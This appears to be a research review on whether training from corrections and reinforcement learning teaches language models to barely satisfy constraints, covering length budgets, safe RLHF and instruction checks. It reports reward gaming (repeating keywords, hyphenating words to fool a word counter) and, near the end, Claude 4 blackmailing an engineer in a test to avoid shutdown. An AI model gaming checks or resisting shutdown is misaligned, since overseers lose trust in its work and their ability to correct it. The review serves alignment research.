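The clearest training evidence on grammar comes from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025). They fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on human corrections and varied the share of training sentences that needed no correction. The last column gives the score on JFLEG, which rewards fluency.

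| Sentences needing no correction | Precision | Recall | JFLEG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.7% | 58.8% | 58.2 |
| 31% | 69.0% | 57.1% | 58.7 |
| 59% | 71.4% | 53.4% | 58.2 |

When the training data contained no correct sentences, the model made many unnecessary changes. Adding some correct sentences raised precision by eight points and lowered recall by less than two. A repair loop that keeps only the corrected outputs discards the answers that already complied, so its data doesn't show which answers need no change or by how much they satisfied the constraint.

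Models can also learn to repeat people's oversights. Staruch and colleagues asked a larger model to fix only the spacing in the human-corrected sentences, but it made other changes in 6–8% of them. The researchers checked a sample and judged most of these changes essential, so the human correctors had missed errors in at least 5% of sentences.

They then trained three models with and without the affected sentences. Adding the sentences as people had left them lowered recall by 0.2 to 1.1 points. In a parallel comparison, adding the versions that the larger model had changed raised recall by 0.65 to 0.8 points. These differences are small but went in the same direction for all three models. A model trained on good-enough corrections seems to learn to leave some errors alone.

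### Corrected translations and fresh ones

Translators can correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing, or translate from scratch. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared the two in news and subtitles, and measured variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words.

In all six comparisons, post-edited translations had less variety than translations written from scratch, by 1.2% to 4.8%. Raw machine output had even less, falling 2.9% to 10.9% below the translations written from scratch. Editors closed about two-thirds of that gap in English-to-German subtitles, but less than a third in German-to-English news.

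The editors may also have kept the length of the machine's drafts. Toral measured how much each translation's length differed from the original's. In one news dataset, this difference was 25% to 39% smaller for post-edits than for fresh translations, and raw machine output was similar to the post-edits. But that dataset is a weak test, because the fresh translations came from Czech originals while the machine had worked from versions in other languages. In the subtitles, the difference was 3% smaller for post-edits in one language pair and 7% larger in the other. If editors tend to keep a draft's length, a person who repairs an answer that is almost at a word limit may well leave its length about the same.

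Readers don't always prefer fresh translations to post-edited ones. In one study Toral cites, 63% of participants preferred the fresh version of a software manual. In another, 49% of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada chose a post-edit and 42% chose a fresh translation. A slight loss of variety probably matters little in a single text, but it could matter more in training data, where it is repeated across thousands of examples.

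A better draft doesn't guarantee a better correction either. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the translation system DeepL produced the best-rated drafts, but post-edits of those drafts averaged 84.5, compared with 89.7 for post-edits of drafts from another system, Systran. This may be because editors check a polished draft less carefully.

A direct test would train one model on post-edits and another on fresh translations of the same texts, then compare the vocabulary and length of their output. Nobody seems to have published one. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) trained a language model on post-edits in five ways, using imitation, two preference methods and combinations of them, but had no comparison model trained on fresh translations. It does show another drawback of saving effort, which is that unedited examples can't form preference pairs because the two versions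 are identical. Of its 9,290 English-to-Russian examples, 57% had no edits, though imitation can still use them.

### What the editor was trying to do

The instructions for making a correction can matter more than whether a person wrote it. Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, trained models to simplify text for language learners under different editing policies. One example sentence included the statement that a bassist "quit before the band ever released a studio album". The model wrote "he left before they released any studio albums" under a policy of replacing difficult words and keeping the structure. It split the original sentence in two and dropped the word "studio" under a policy of broader rewriting.

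Four language models wrote candidate simplifications, and one of the four also judged which candidates fitted the policy best and worst. Wu and colleagues trained on these preference pairs and compared the results with training to imitate simplifications written by paid online volunteers. Each cell below gives the score for the word-replacement policy, then the score for broader rewriting, which uses a different scale.

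| Model | Before training | Imitating people's versions | Judge's preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 35.5, 68.9 | 36.7, 69.6 | 43.3, 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.0, 65.0 | 42.4, 64.9 | 43.7, 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2, 66.9 | 35.4, 68.4 | 43.7, 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.7, 68.0 | 40.4, 68.4 | 43.9, 70.3 |

Training on the judge's pairs gave better results in every comparison, even when both methods used the same number of examples. But one group learned by comparison and the other by imitation, so the human choices may not explain the weaker results. A fairer test of how examples are chosen used preference pairs throughout and selected them with a general quality score instead of the policy. Models trained on those pairs did better at broader rewriting (72.4 to 73.5) and worse at word replacement (41.5 to 42.2).

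Human-written examples did much better when the writers were professionals. Wu and colleagues also trained models on news articles that expert editors had simplified, often by adding explanations. Deletions made up 48% of the editors' changes and explanations 17%. For Qwen2.5 7B, those shares were 72% and 8% before training, and 46% and 15% after it was trained to imitate the editors. This was closer to the editors' mix than the model trained on the judge's pairs came. The two trained models had about the same general quality score, but the one trained on the editors' work wrote less coherent text by an automatic measure.

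So a model can learn an editor's habits without anyone writing them down as rules, but learning where to apply them is harder. Only 11% of the explanations added by the judge-trained Qwen model matched one of the editor's, even counting partial matches. Another human editor might not match closely either, since there are many reasonable places to explain something.

Professional editors make many changes that a script would miss. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs by language models, mostly fiction. The most common reasons were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). About 30% of the edits other than deletions changed the meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity with a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. One writer replaced a vague phrase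 about "unsaid words" with the fact that a character hadn't told people her boyfriend was Black.

That edit makes the story more specific, which a minimal correction would not have done. It also adds a fact the model had no access to. Training on many such edits could teach a model to write more vivid fiction, but could also make invented details more likely in factual answers.

The writers disagreed about how much to change. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, they averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. In a separate comparison, professional writers preferred text edited by writers to text edited by language models, and preferred both to the unedited originals. These preferences are good evidence that the edits improved the paragraphs, but Chakrabarty and colleagues used the edits as examples in prompts and did not retrain a model on them.

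### Corrections that are only somewhat better

Human corrections don't have to be perfect to be useful. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, analyse a system that learns from users who improve its output without necessarily finding the best one. In each round, the system sees a request $x$ and offers an output $y$, and the user returns a correction $\bar{y}$. If $U$ is the usefulness of an output and $y^*$ is the best possible output, the correction must satisfy

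$$U(x,\bar{y}) - U(x,y) \ge \alpha\,\big(U(x,y^*) - U(x,y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer is worth 4 points and the best possible one is worth 10. A correction worth 7 closes half the gap, so it meets the condition with $\alpha = 0.5$.

The learning rule is simple. The system describes each output by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, gives each feature a weight, and offers the output with the highest weighted total. After a correction, it changes the weights by

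$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \phi(x,\bar{y}) - \phi(x,y).$$

The update raises the weights of features that are stronger in the correction and lowers those of features that are stronger in the original. It does not require a measure of how useful either output was.

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by the average regret, which is how much less useful the system's outputs are than the best ones. They let individual corrections fall short of the condition by an amount $\xi_t$ in round $t$, and prove that after $T$ rounds

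$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $w_*$ contains the weights that describe the user's true preferences, and $R$ is the largest possible length of a feature list. The proof assumes that usefulness is a weighted total of the features. The learned weights grow in length by at most $2R\sqrt{T}$, while their overlap with the true weights grows by exactly the usefulness that the corrections add. The corrections therefore can't keep adding much usefulness for long. Since each one closes at least a share $\alpha$ of the remaining gap, the gap must shrink too.

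If every correction meets the condition, the first term is zero and the average regret falls towards zero, however small $\alpha$ is. Weak corrections only slow learning. If each one closes a tenth of the gap instead of all of it, reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general, even with perfect corrections.

That is encouraging for light repairs, but the condition fails if people stop improving answers once they are good enough. Suppose a user raises any answer worth less than 7 points to 7 and leaves the rest alone. Once the system produces answers worth 7, the user changes nothing and the weights stop changing. The best answer is still worth 3 points more, so each round falls short of the condition by $3\alpha$ and the first term of the bound stays at 3. The theory therefore allows the system to stay 3 points below the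 best answer forever. If an answer worth 7 only just complies with the constraint, the system learns to barely comply.

Shivaswamy and Joachims studied web searches by 16 students and treated clicks as corrections, moving the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list. The new order was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. Most of the remaining cases contained no correction, because the student had clicked only the first result or nothing.

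### When silence means good enough

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) train a robot using both a supervisor's decisions to take control and their decisions not to. When the supervisor takes over, the robot learns from the supervisor's actions and also learns that its own behaviour had become unacceptable, while the absence of a takeover teaches it that its behaviour was good enough. Spencer and colleagues use these judgements to constrain the robot's estimate of how good its situation and actions are. In a driving task, their method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

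Unlike an automatic safety filter, a supervisor has no fixed rule for stepping in. *RLIF* (2023) models the decision as a gap in value. For a situation $s$, the supervisor may step in when

$$Q(s, a_{\text{person}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) > \delta,$$

where $Q$ rates each action and $\delta$ is the supervisor's tolerance. *MILE* (2025) makes a similar assumption, except that the supervisor has to guess what the robot will do next. If the person's action is worth 10 and the tolerance is 2, a robot whose actions are worth 8.5 will never trigger a correction. If it learns only from interventions, it has no reason to improve further.

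When the task also rewards speed, this kind of feedback could teach a robot to operate close to the point where a supervisor would intervene. Suppose a supervisor takes over whenever a delivery robot comes within 1 metre of a wall, and the fastest route runs right beside the wall. The supervisor doesn't take over if the robot passes at 1.1 metres or at 3 metres, so the robot earns the most reward by staying just over 1 metre away.

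Two things make this less worrying. First, people don't always take over at the same distance. If that distance varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a robot that passes at 1.1 metres triggers a takeover 31% of the time, and one that passes at 1.5 metres does so less than 1% of the time. A robot that loses time or reward at each takeover therefore benefits from keeping a margin. Second, a careful supervisor steps in well before a crash, so a robot that barely satisfies the supervisor may still be at a safe distance from the wall.

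Real people are also less reliable than the supervisors in these models. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, which supports treating an intervention as a sign of trouble. But the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so many corrections failed even the modest requirement of being somewhat better, at least when judged one action at a time. The paper recommends using corrections as soft guidance rather than as actions to copy.

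*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), which used a simulated moon lander, comes closest to measuring behaviour near the intervention point. In some experiments, an automatic rule intervened at vertical speeds that the expert pilot sometimes used. The trained lander then descended more slowly than the expert had, so it didn't simply copy the expert and accept the interventions. But avoiding them required slowing down, so the lander may still have stayed only just below the speed that triggers the rule. Testing for bare compliance would require comparing the trained lander's speeds with that trigger speed. With a human supervisor, an experimenter could record the robot's distance from the wall at every takeover, then check how close it comes to the wall after training.

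## Does reinforcement learning push models up against their constraints?

Reinforcement learning can push a language model to the edge of a constraint even without minimal corrections. If answers become more useful as they approach a limit, the most useful permitted answer is at the limit. Similarly, a delivery robot rewarded for speed can learn to pass just outside the distance at which its supervisor takes over.

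### The price of one more word

Suppose each word of an answer adds 0.01 of value up to 120 words, and further words add nothing. Under a 100-word limit, the best answer has exactly 100 words. If the limit is 130 words, a 120-word answer already has the maximum value and leaves ten words unused.

The general rule is called complementary slackness. To find the length $n$ that maximises usefulness $U(n)$ under a limit $b$, we can charge a price $\lambda$ for each word and maximise $U(n) - \lambda(n - b)$. If $U$ rises at a steady or falling rate, the best permitted length $n^*$ and the right price $\lambda^*$ satisfy

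$$\lambda^* \ge 0, \qquad b - n^* \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^*(b - n^*) = 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier is the value of one more permitted word, and $b - n^*$ is the slack. Their product is zero, so a limit can have slack or a positive multiplier, but not both. In the example, the multiplier is 0.01 under the 100-word limit and zero under the 130-word limit.

Optimisation doesn't always push a model up against its constraints. If 60 words answer a question completely, a 100-word limit changes nothing. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't push the model towards the limit either.

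### Why an imprecise model keeps its distance

A model that can't control its length exactly has a reason to stay away from the limit. Suppose exceeding 100 words costs 1, and lengths vary normally around an average $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$. Ignoring the tiny chance of passing 120 words, the expected reward is

$$0.01\mu - \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{100 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

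Raising the average length by one word adds 0.01 to the reward but makes the penalty more likely. The two effects balance when $\phi(m/\sigma)/\sigma = 0.01$, where $m = 100 - \mu$ is the average slack and $\phi$ is the normal density.

| Standard deviation | Best average slack | Violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 0 words | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 0.7% | 0.94 |
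| 5 | 10.2 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 4.8% | 0.79 |

A more precise model keeps less slack and breaks the limit less often, so shrinking slack isn't necessarily a bad sign. But with less slack, the model is more likely to fail if the limit drops. Suppose a new checker counts a few dashes as words, which lowers the effective limit to 97. The model with a standard deviation of 5 would then break the limit 7.5% of the time, and the one with a standard deviation of 1 would break it 61% of the time.

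The best slack grows slowly as the penalty increases. With a standard deviation of 5, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 increases the best slack only from 10.2 to 14.8 words. If the penalty is below 0.2, though, the model does better by ignoring the limit and writing 120 words.

The shape of the penalty matters more. Suppose the developer penalizes each word over the limit instead of applying a flat penalty. Raising the average length by one word still adds 0.01 to the reward, but it now also adds an expected penalty equal to the per-word penalty times the chance of being over the limit. With a penalty of 0.02 per word, the model maximizes reward by aiming for exactly 100 words and exceeding the limit half the time, however precise it is. With a penalty of 0.1 per word, it maximizes reward by exceeding the limit 10% of the time.

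### The next-best way round a rule

These calculations assume that the checker counts words as the developer would. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what an optimiser does when a rule has gaps. In his main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that no list covers, and later to paying humans to hand out the heroin. Similar plans score well for the same reasons the original did, so after each patch the AI tends to choose a plan close to the one just blocked.

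The argument applies to systems that search for whatever scores best, when there are too many alternatives for anyone to list and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because a player banned from the centre square has no nearly identical move to choose instead.

Answer length in words is a similarly simple domain. The nearest permitted alternative to a 120-word answer is a 100-word answer, which the developer would accept. Defining a word is less simple. If the checker splits text at spaces, a model can use twenty hyphens to join forty words into pairs, so that a 120-word answer counts as 100. That answer earns a reward of 1.2, while an answer that is actually 100 words long earns 1. If the developer bans hyphens, the model can use slashes instead.

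Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed that a system could learn what its patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, receives a rule against breaking white vases, then breaks a blue one. After several such rules, it could infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. Even the rule about white vases requires some generalisation, because the robot must recognise them in any light. Armstrong leaves open whether this would work for subtler rules, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

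A language model that had seen bans on hyphens and slashes might well infer that it shouldn't hide words from the checker. It wouldn't need to be certain to avoid doing so. Hiding words adds 0.2 to the reward and a penalty subtracts 1, so hiding them raises the expected reward only if the chance of a penalty is below 20%. But if training continues with a checker that misses underscores, answers with underscores will earn 1.2 whenever the model tries them, and training will reinforce them even if the model understands the rule perfectly. Armstrong's proposal therefore has to improve both the model and whatever assigns the reward, perhaps a learned judge trained on past patches.

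In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions looks hopeless, but doubted that sensible developers would build advanced systems that way. Current methods for limiting the harmfulness and length of models' responses take roughly this approach, but with much weaker systems and often with learned judges.

### Limits on average harm

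Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that a second model predicts people will prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this second model into a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe answers. They wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but that is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Training increases the penalty for harm while the average cost is too high and reduces it once the model meets the limit.

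Safe RLHF applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model, and between rounds searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. According to human labellers, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model also became more helpful. By the third round, the model was already fairly safe, and training mostly maintained its safety while making it more helpful. Complementary slackness would predict this, because a limit that the model already meets gets little or no weight in training.

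A limit on the average cost of a model's answers lets very safe answers make up for unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5, an average of −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. The paper's method, RePO, penalises every positive cost and ignores negative ones.

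The table compares the two methods on Alpaca and on Llama 3.2 3B. A lower cost means less harm, and the last column gives the change in the helpfulness score.

| Model and training | Answers within the limit | Average cost | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before | 43.99% | 6.24 | – |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | −12.50 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca, RePO | 96.08% | −13.85 | +1.01 |
| Llama, before | 41.59% | 7.51 | – |
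| Llama, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | −6.92 | −1.20 |
| Llama, RePO | 91.46% | −12.43 | +0.16 |

After Safe RLHF, Llama's average harm was well below the limit of zero, but 23% of its answers were above it. Neither model's average rose to zero, so these results don't show optimisation pushing average harm to the limit. Perhaps safe answers were often helpful too, or training ended before the penalty on harm had fallen far enough to let the average rise. Safe RLHF also lets developers require an average some distance below zero, which sets a margin for the model as a whole.

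RePO's penalty is zero for every safe answer, so it doesn't directly reward extra safety, yet its models had lower average costs. This may be because, as in the calculation for an imprecise model, a model whose costs vary from answer to answer has to aim well inside the limit to avoid frequent penalties. RePO also never reduces the weight on violations during training.

The cost model may also overstate how safe the models became, because it scored answers during training too. GPT-4 rated only 72% of answers safe from the Alpaca model trained with RePO, and 51% from the one trained with Safe RLHF. The GPT-4 evaluation used largely different prompts and also rated fewer of the untrained model's answers safe, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the cost model's, but both ranked RePO as safer than Safe RLHF.

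More recent methods replace the limit on average harm with stronger requirements. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the distribution of harm in the trained model's responses with that of a reference model. The trained model should exceed any given level of harm no more often than the reference does. This prevents harmless responses from offsetting very harmful ones, but the result depends on the reference being safe enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper's own method balances reward against harm while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights, so it has to stay in place, like a safety filter.

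### How close models come to a length budget

Length is easier to measure than harm, and a 2026 experiment with length budgets does show a model settling near its limit. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained small reasoning models on maths problems with a budget for the average number of tokens per answer. For an answer of length $L$ and a budget $B$, the reward is

$$r - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\, 0\right),$$

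where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The price $\lambda$ rises while the average length is over budget and falls while it is under.

With every budget tried, from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the average answer length in training quickly fell below the budget and then stayed near it, even though the model was never shown an answer trimmed to the budget. Longer reasoning helps with difficult problems, and the penalty on length falls whenever the average is under the budget, so answers can grow again.

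Answer lengths again varied widely around the average. On test problems, the model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on MATH, a standard problem set, and 3,976 on the much harder AIME competition. Compensation is useful here because hard problems warrant more tokens. Halving the budget to 1,000 reduced accuracy across four tests from 50.3% to 47.1%.

Liu and colleagues also tried the formula without the maximum, so that every token saved below the budget earned extra reward. Early in training, the model's answers became extremely short and useless. A strong incentive to leave room below a limit can therefore do more damage than no such incentive.

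A milder incentive can work. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a reasoning model to follow token budgets stated in its prompts. They first asked for an exact length and penalised errors in either direction, then trained a version called L1-Max with an upper limit. Its reward is zero for a wrong answer, and for a correct one it is

$$\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(B - L) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

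where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.0003$, the value they used for exact lengths, a correct answer scores 0.5 at the budget, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer.

This reward favours stopping short of the budget on easy problems but not on hard ones. If the model solves an easy problem 90% of the time whether it stops 1,000 tokens early or uses the whole budget, it earns 0.72 on average by stopping early and 0.45 by using the whole budget. If it solves a hard problem 30% of the time when it stops early and 60% of the time when it uses the whole budget, the averages are 0.24 and 0.30. L1-Max did adapt its length to difficulty, and it sometimes solved more problems than the exact-length version with only half as many tokens.

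The exact-length version came within about 3% of its target on average in maths, but answers that were too long and too short partly cancel out in that average. The typical (root mean square) error for a single answer was 18%, which fell to 10% after another 500 training steps. If errors of these sizes were normally distributed, keeping violations of a 1,000-token budget to 1% would require a margin of about 430 tokens before the extra training and 230 after it. Control was weaker outside maths. On general-knowledge questions, the typical error was 43%, falling to 33% with more training.

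Developers have since used L1's rewards in larger models. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps of exact-length training followed by about 100 steps with the L1-Max reward. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) instead gives a model one token budget for several problems and doesn't penalize tokens used within it. Long reasoning on an early problem can leave too few tokens for a later one, which gives the model a reason to be brief on each. The paper reports that models trained this way also reason more briefly on single problems, so a hard cutoff doesn't necessarily teach a model to use its whole budget.

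Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of penalties in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained multi-turn agents with budgets for tokens, software calls or steps, and told the agents at every turn how much remained. Of the eleven objectives they tested, a fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget generally produced the most reliable compliance. A penalty that grows smoothly with the excess most often gave the highest success rate within a particular budget.

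That trade-off is consistent with the word-limit example, in which a flat penalty creates slack and a gradual one tolerates small violations. The agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't trained on. Lamb and colleagues point out that a single constraint across all budgets would let an agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it on looser ones, which is the same problem as safety compensation. Two of their rewards therefore use a separate learned penalty weight for each budget.

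### When passing the check is all that counts

Length budgets usually come with a reward for solving the task. Pyatkin and colleagues instead rewarded only compliance when they trained models by reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check, such as including certain keywords. One test prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never answered the question.

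This answer uses the keywords far more often than necessary, so it isn't close to any numerical limit, but it is an extreme case of complying only in form. When every passing answer earns the same reward, the reward doesn't favour useful answers.

The table shows the effect on a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already gone through preference training. The familiar constraints come from IFEval, a standard test whose constraints were also in the training data. The unfamiliar ones come from a harder test that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality.

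| Training | Familiar constraints | Unfamiliar constraints | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for compliance only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for compliance and quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward adds 1 to a compliant answer's score if a judge of general quality rates the answer above a threshold, and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. Training with this reward restored most of the lost quality but reversed much of the improvement in compliance, especially on unfamiliar constraints. A reward for quality is necessary to avoid useless answers, but it also pushes the model back towards a limit whenever the best answer would exceed it.

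Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with preference training on pairs built from the same prompts and checks, starting both from the same model. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7 on familiar constraints and 30.6 on unfamiliar ones, while preference training scored 79.7 and 29.3. With this data, most of the advantage of reinforcement learning was therefore on constraints the model had practised.

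A better judge may reduce the trade-off. *VerIF* (2025) checks some constraints with code and others with a language model. Removing the language-model judge lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7. Training on five types of constraint also improved performance on most types that weren't in the training data. *STAIF* (2026) trains separately on soft constraints, using preferences, and hard constraints, using verified rewards.

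### The most helpful answer that policy allows

OpenAI's current safety training explicitly aims to make models as helpful as the rules permit. Earlier models learned mainly to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the new method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. For example, if someone asks how car thieves work, the policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods.

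During reinforcement learning, one judge scores an answer's safety, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is $h \times s$, so an answer with a serious violation gets no reward, while one with a mild violation loses only part of it. A refusal that offers good alternatives can also score well, because indirect help counts towards helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues compared a controlled pair of models, which differed only in their safety training, and also GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an older model trained to refuse. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests and kept it about the same on other requests. It also raised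 the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale, by teaching the model to offer cautions, alternatives and permitted information.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal, safe completion | Judged more helpful: refusal, safe completion |
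|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87%, 90% | 30%, 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85%, 90% | 32%, 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In theory, this reward could push answers up to the policy's limit or slightly past it. Suppose helpfulness equals the amount of detail in an answer, from 0 to 1, and policy allows up to 0.6. An answer at the limit scores 0.6. If the safety score then falls by 0.1 for each extra 0.1 of detail, an answer with 0.8 scores $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so a mild violation scores higher than full compliance at the limit. If the safety score falls by 0.25 for each extra 0.1, the same answer scores 0.4, and the best direct answer is exactly at the limit. In either case, a refusal with excellent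 alternatives could score higher than the best direct answer without coming near the limit.

The evidence differs by type of request. For ambiguous requests, such as a question about igniting fireworks from a distance, GPT-5's new training brought answers back within the limit. o3 gave detailed technical specifications when the question was worded neutrally and refused when the wording suggested bad intent. GPT-5 answered the neutral version by withholding the specifications and pointing to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

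For malicious requests, safe-completion training replaced refusals, which are far inside the limit, with fuller answers that may be closer to it. In the controlled pair, violations rose slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra violations were probably mild. Across all the human ratings, answers shifted from "unsafe" and "borderline unsafe" towards the safe end of the scale, so any move towards the limit on malicious requests didn't make answers less safe overall. A direct test would measure how much more detail each safe answer could include before it broke the policy.

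*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing but tries to make refusals more informative and constructive.

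## Do corrected models learn the purpose of a constraint or only where its limit lies?

Suppose a hospital bans patients' names from its published case summaries, and two language models train on the same corrected summaries. Both learn to leave out every name, and they write identical summaries of familiar cases. Then a doctor asks for a picture to go with a summary, and the patient's file contains a close-up of an unusual tattoo. Whoever wrote the rule never thought about pictures. One model picks the close-up because it shows no name, while the other warns that people who know the patient would recognise the tattoo.

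The corrections fit both readings of the rule, so they can't explain this difference. Yakovleva and colleagues found that what a model learns from small edits can carry over to instructions it never trained on, but their test prompts stated each instruction. Nobody has written an instruction about tattoos, so a model can only get this case right by understanding what the rule is for.

Developers want models that understand the purpose of a constraint. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A Model Spec describes how a developer wants its models to behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect"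 the document and is testing new training methods to teach them its values.

### Showing the reason as well as the action

Anthropic ran into this problem when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several attempts to train the behaviour away.

The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios that resembled the test. In each one, an AI system has a strong goal and a chance to reach it unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival system. Claude wrote the responses, and a judge model kept about 10,000 in which Claude resisted the temptation. For a second dataset, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it answered, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They then deleted those instructions from the training data and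 again kept only the responses in which Claude resisted. Claude behaved well in both datasets, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons when it had the extra instructions.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
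|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Right action with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples that showed only the right action removed about a third of the misbehaviour, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons raised that to more than four-fifths. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But the extra instructions may have improved the actions as well as the explanations. In one sample, Claude also planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

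In the advice dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. One user is a security architect for a power grid, where automated defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number and bases its answer on what the limit is for. It asks why the earlier response caused a blackout and whether anyone has fixed the causes, since otherwise a higher limit would only allow a bigger failure.

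Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, but this looks like narrow compliance in a released product.

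In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of a Model Spec, and rewrote it to fit better. Without that step, the answers were still reasonable, but training on them left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test minimal edits of the drafts, so we don't know how much of the benefit needed a full rewrite.

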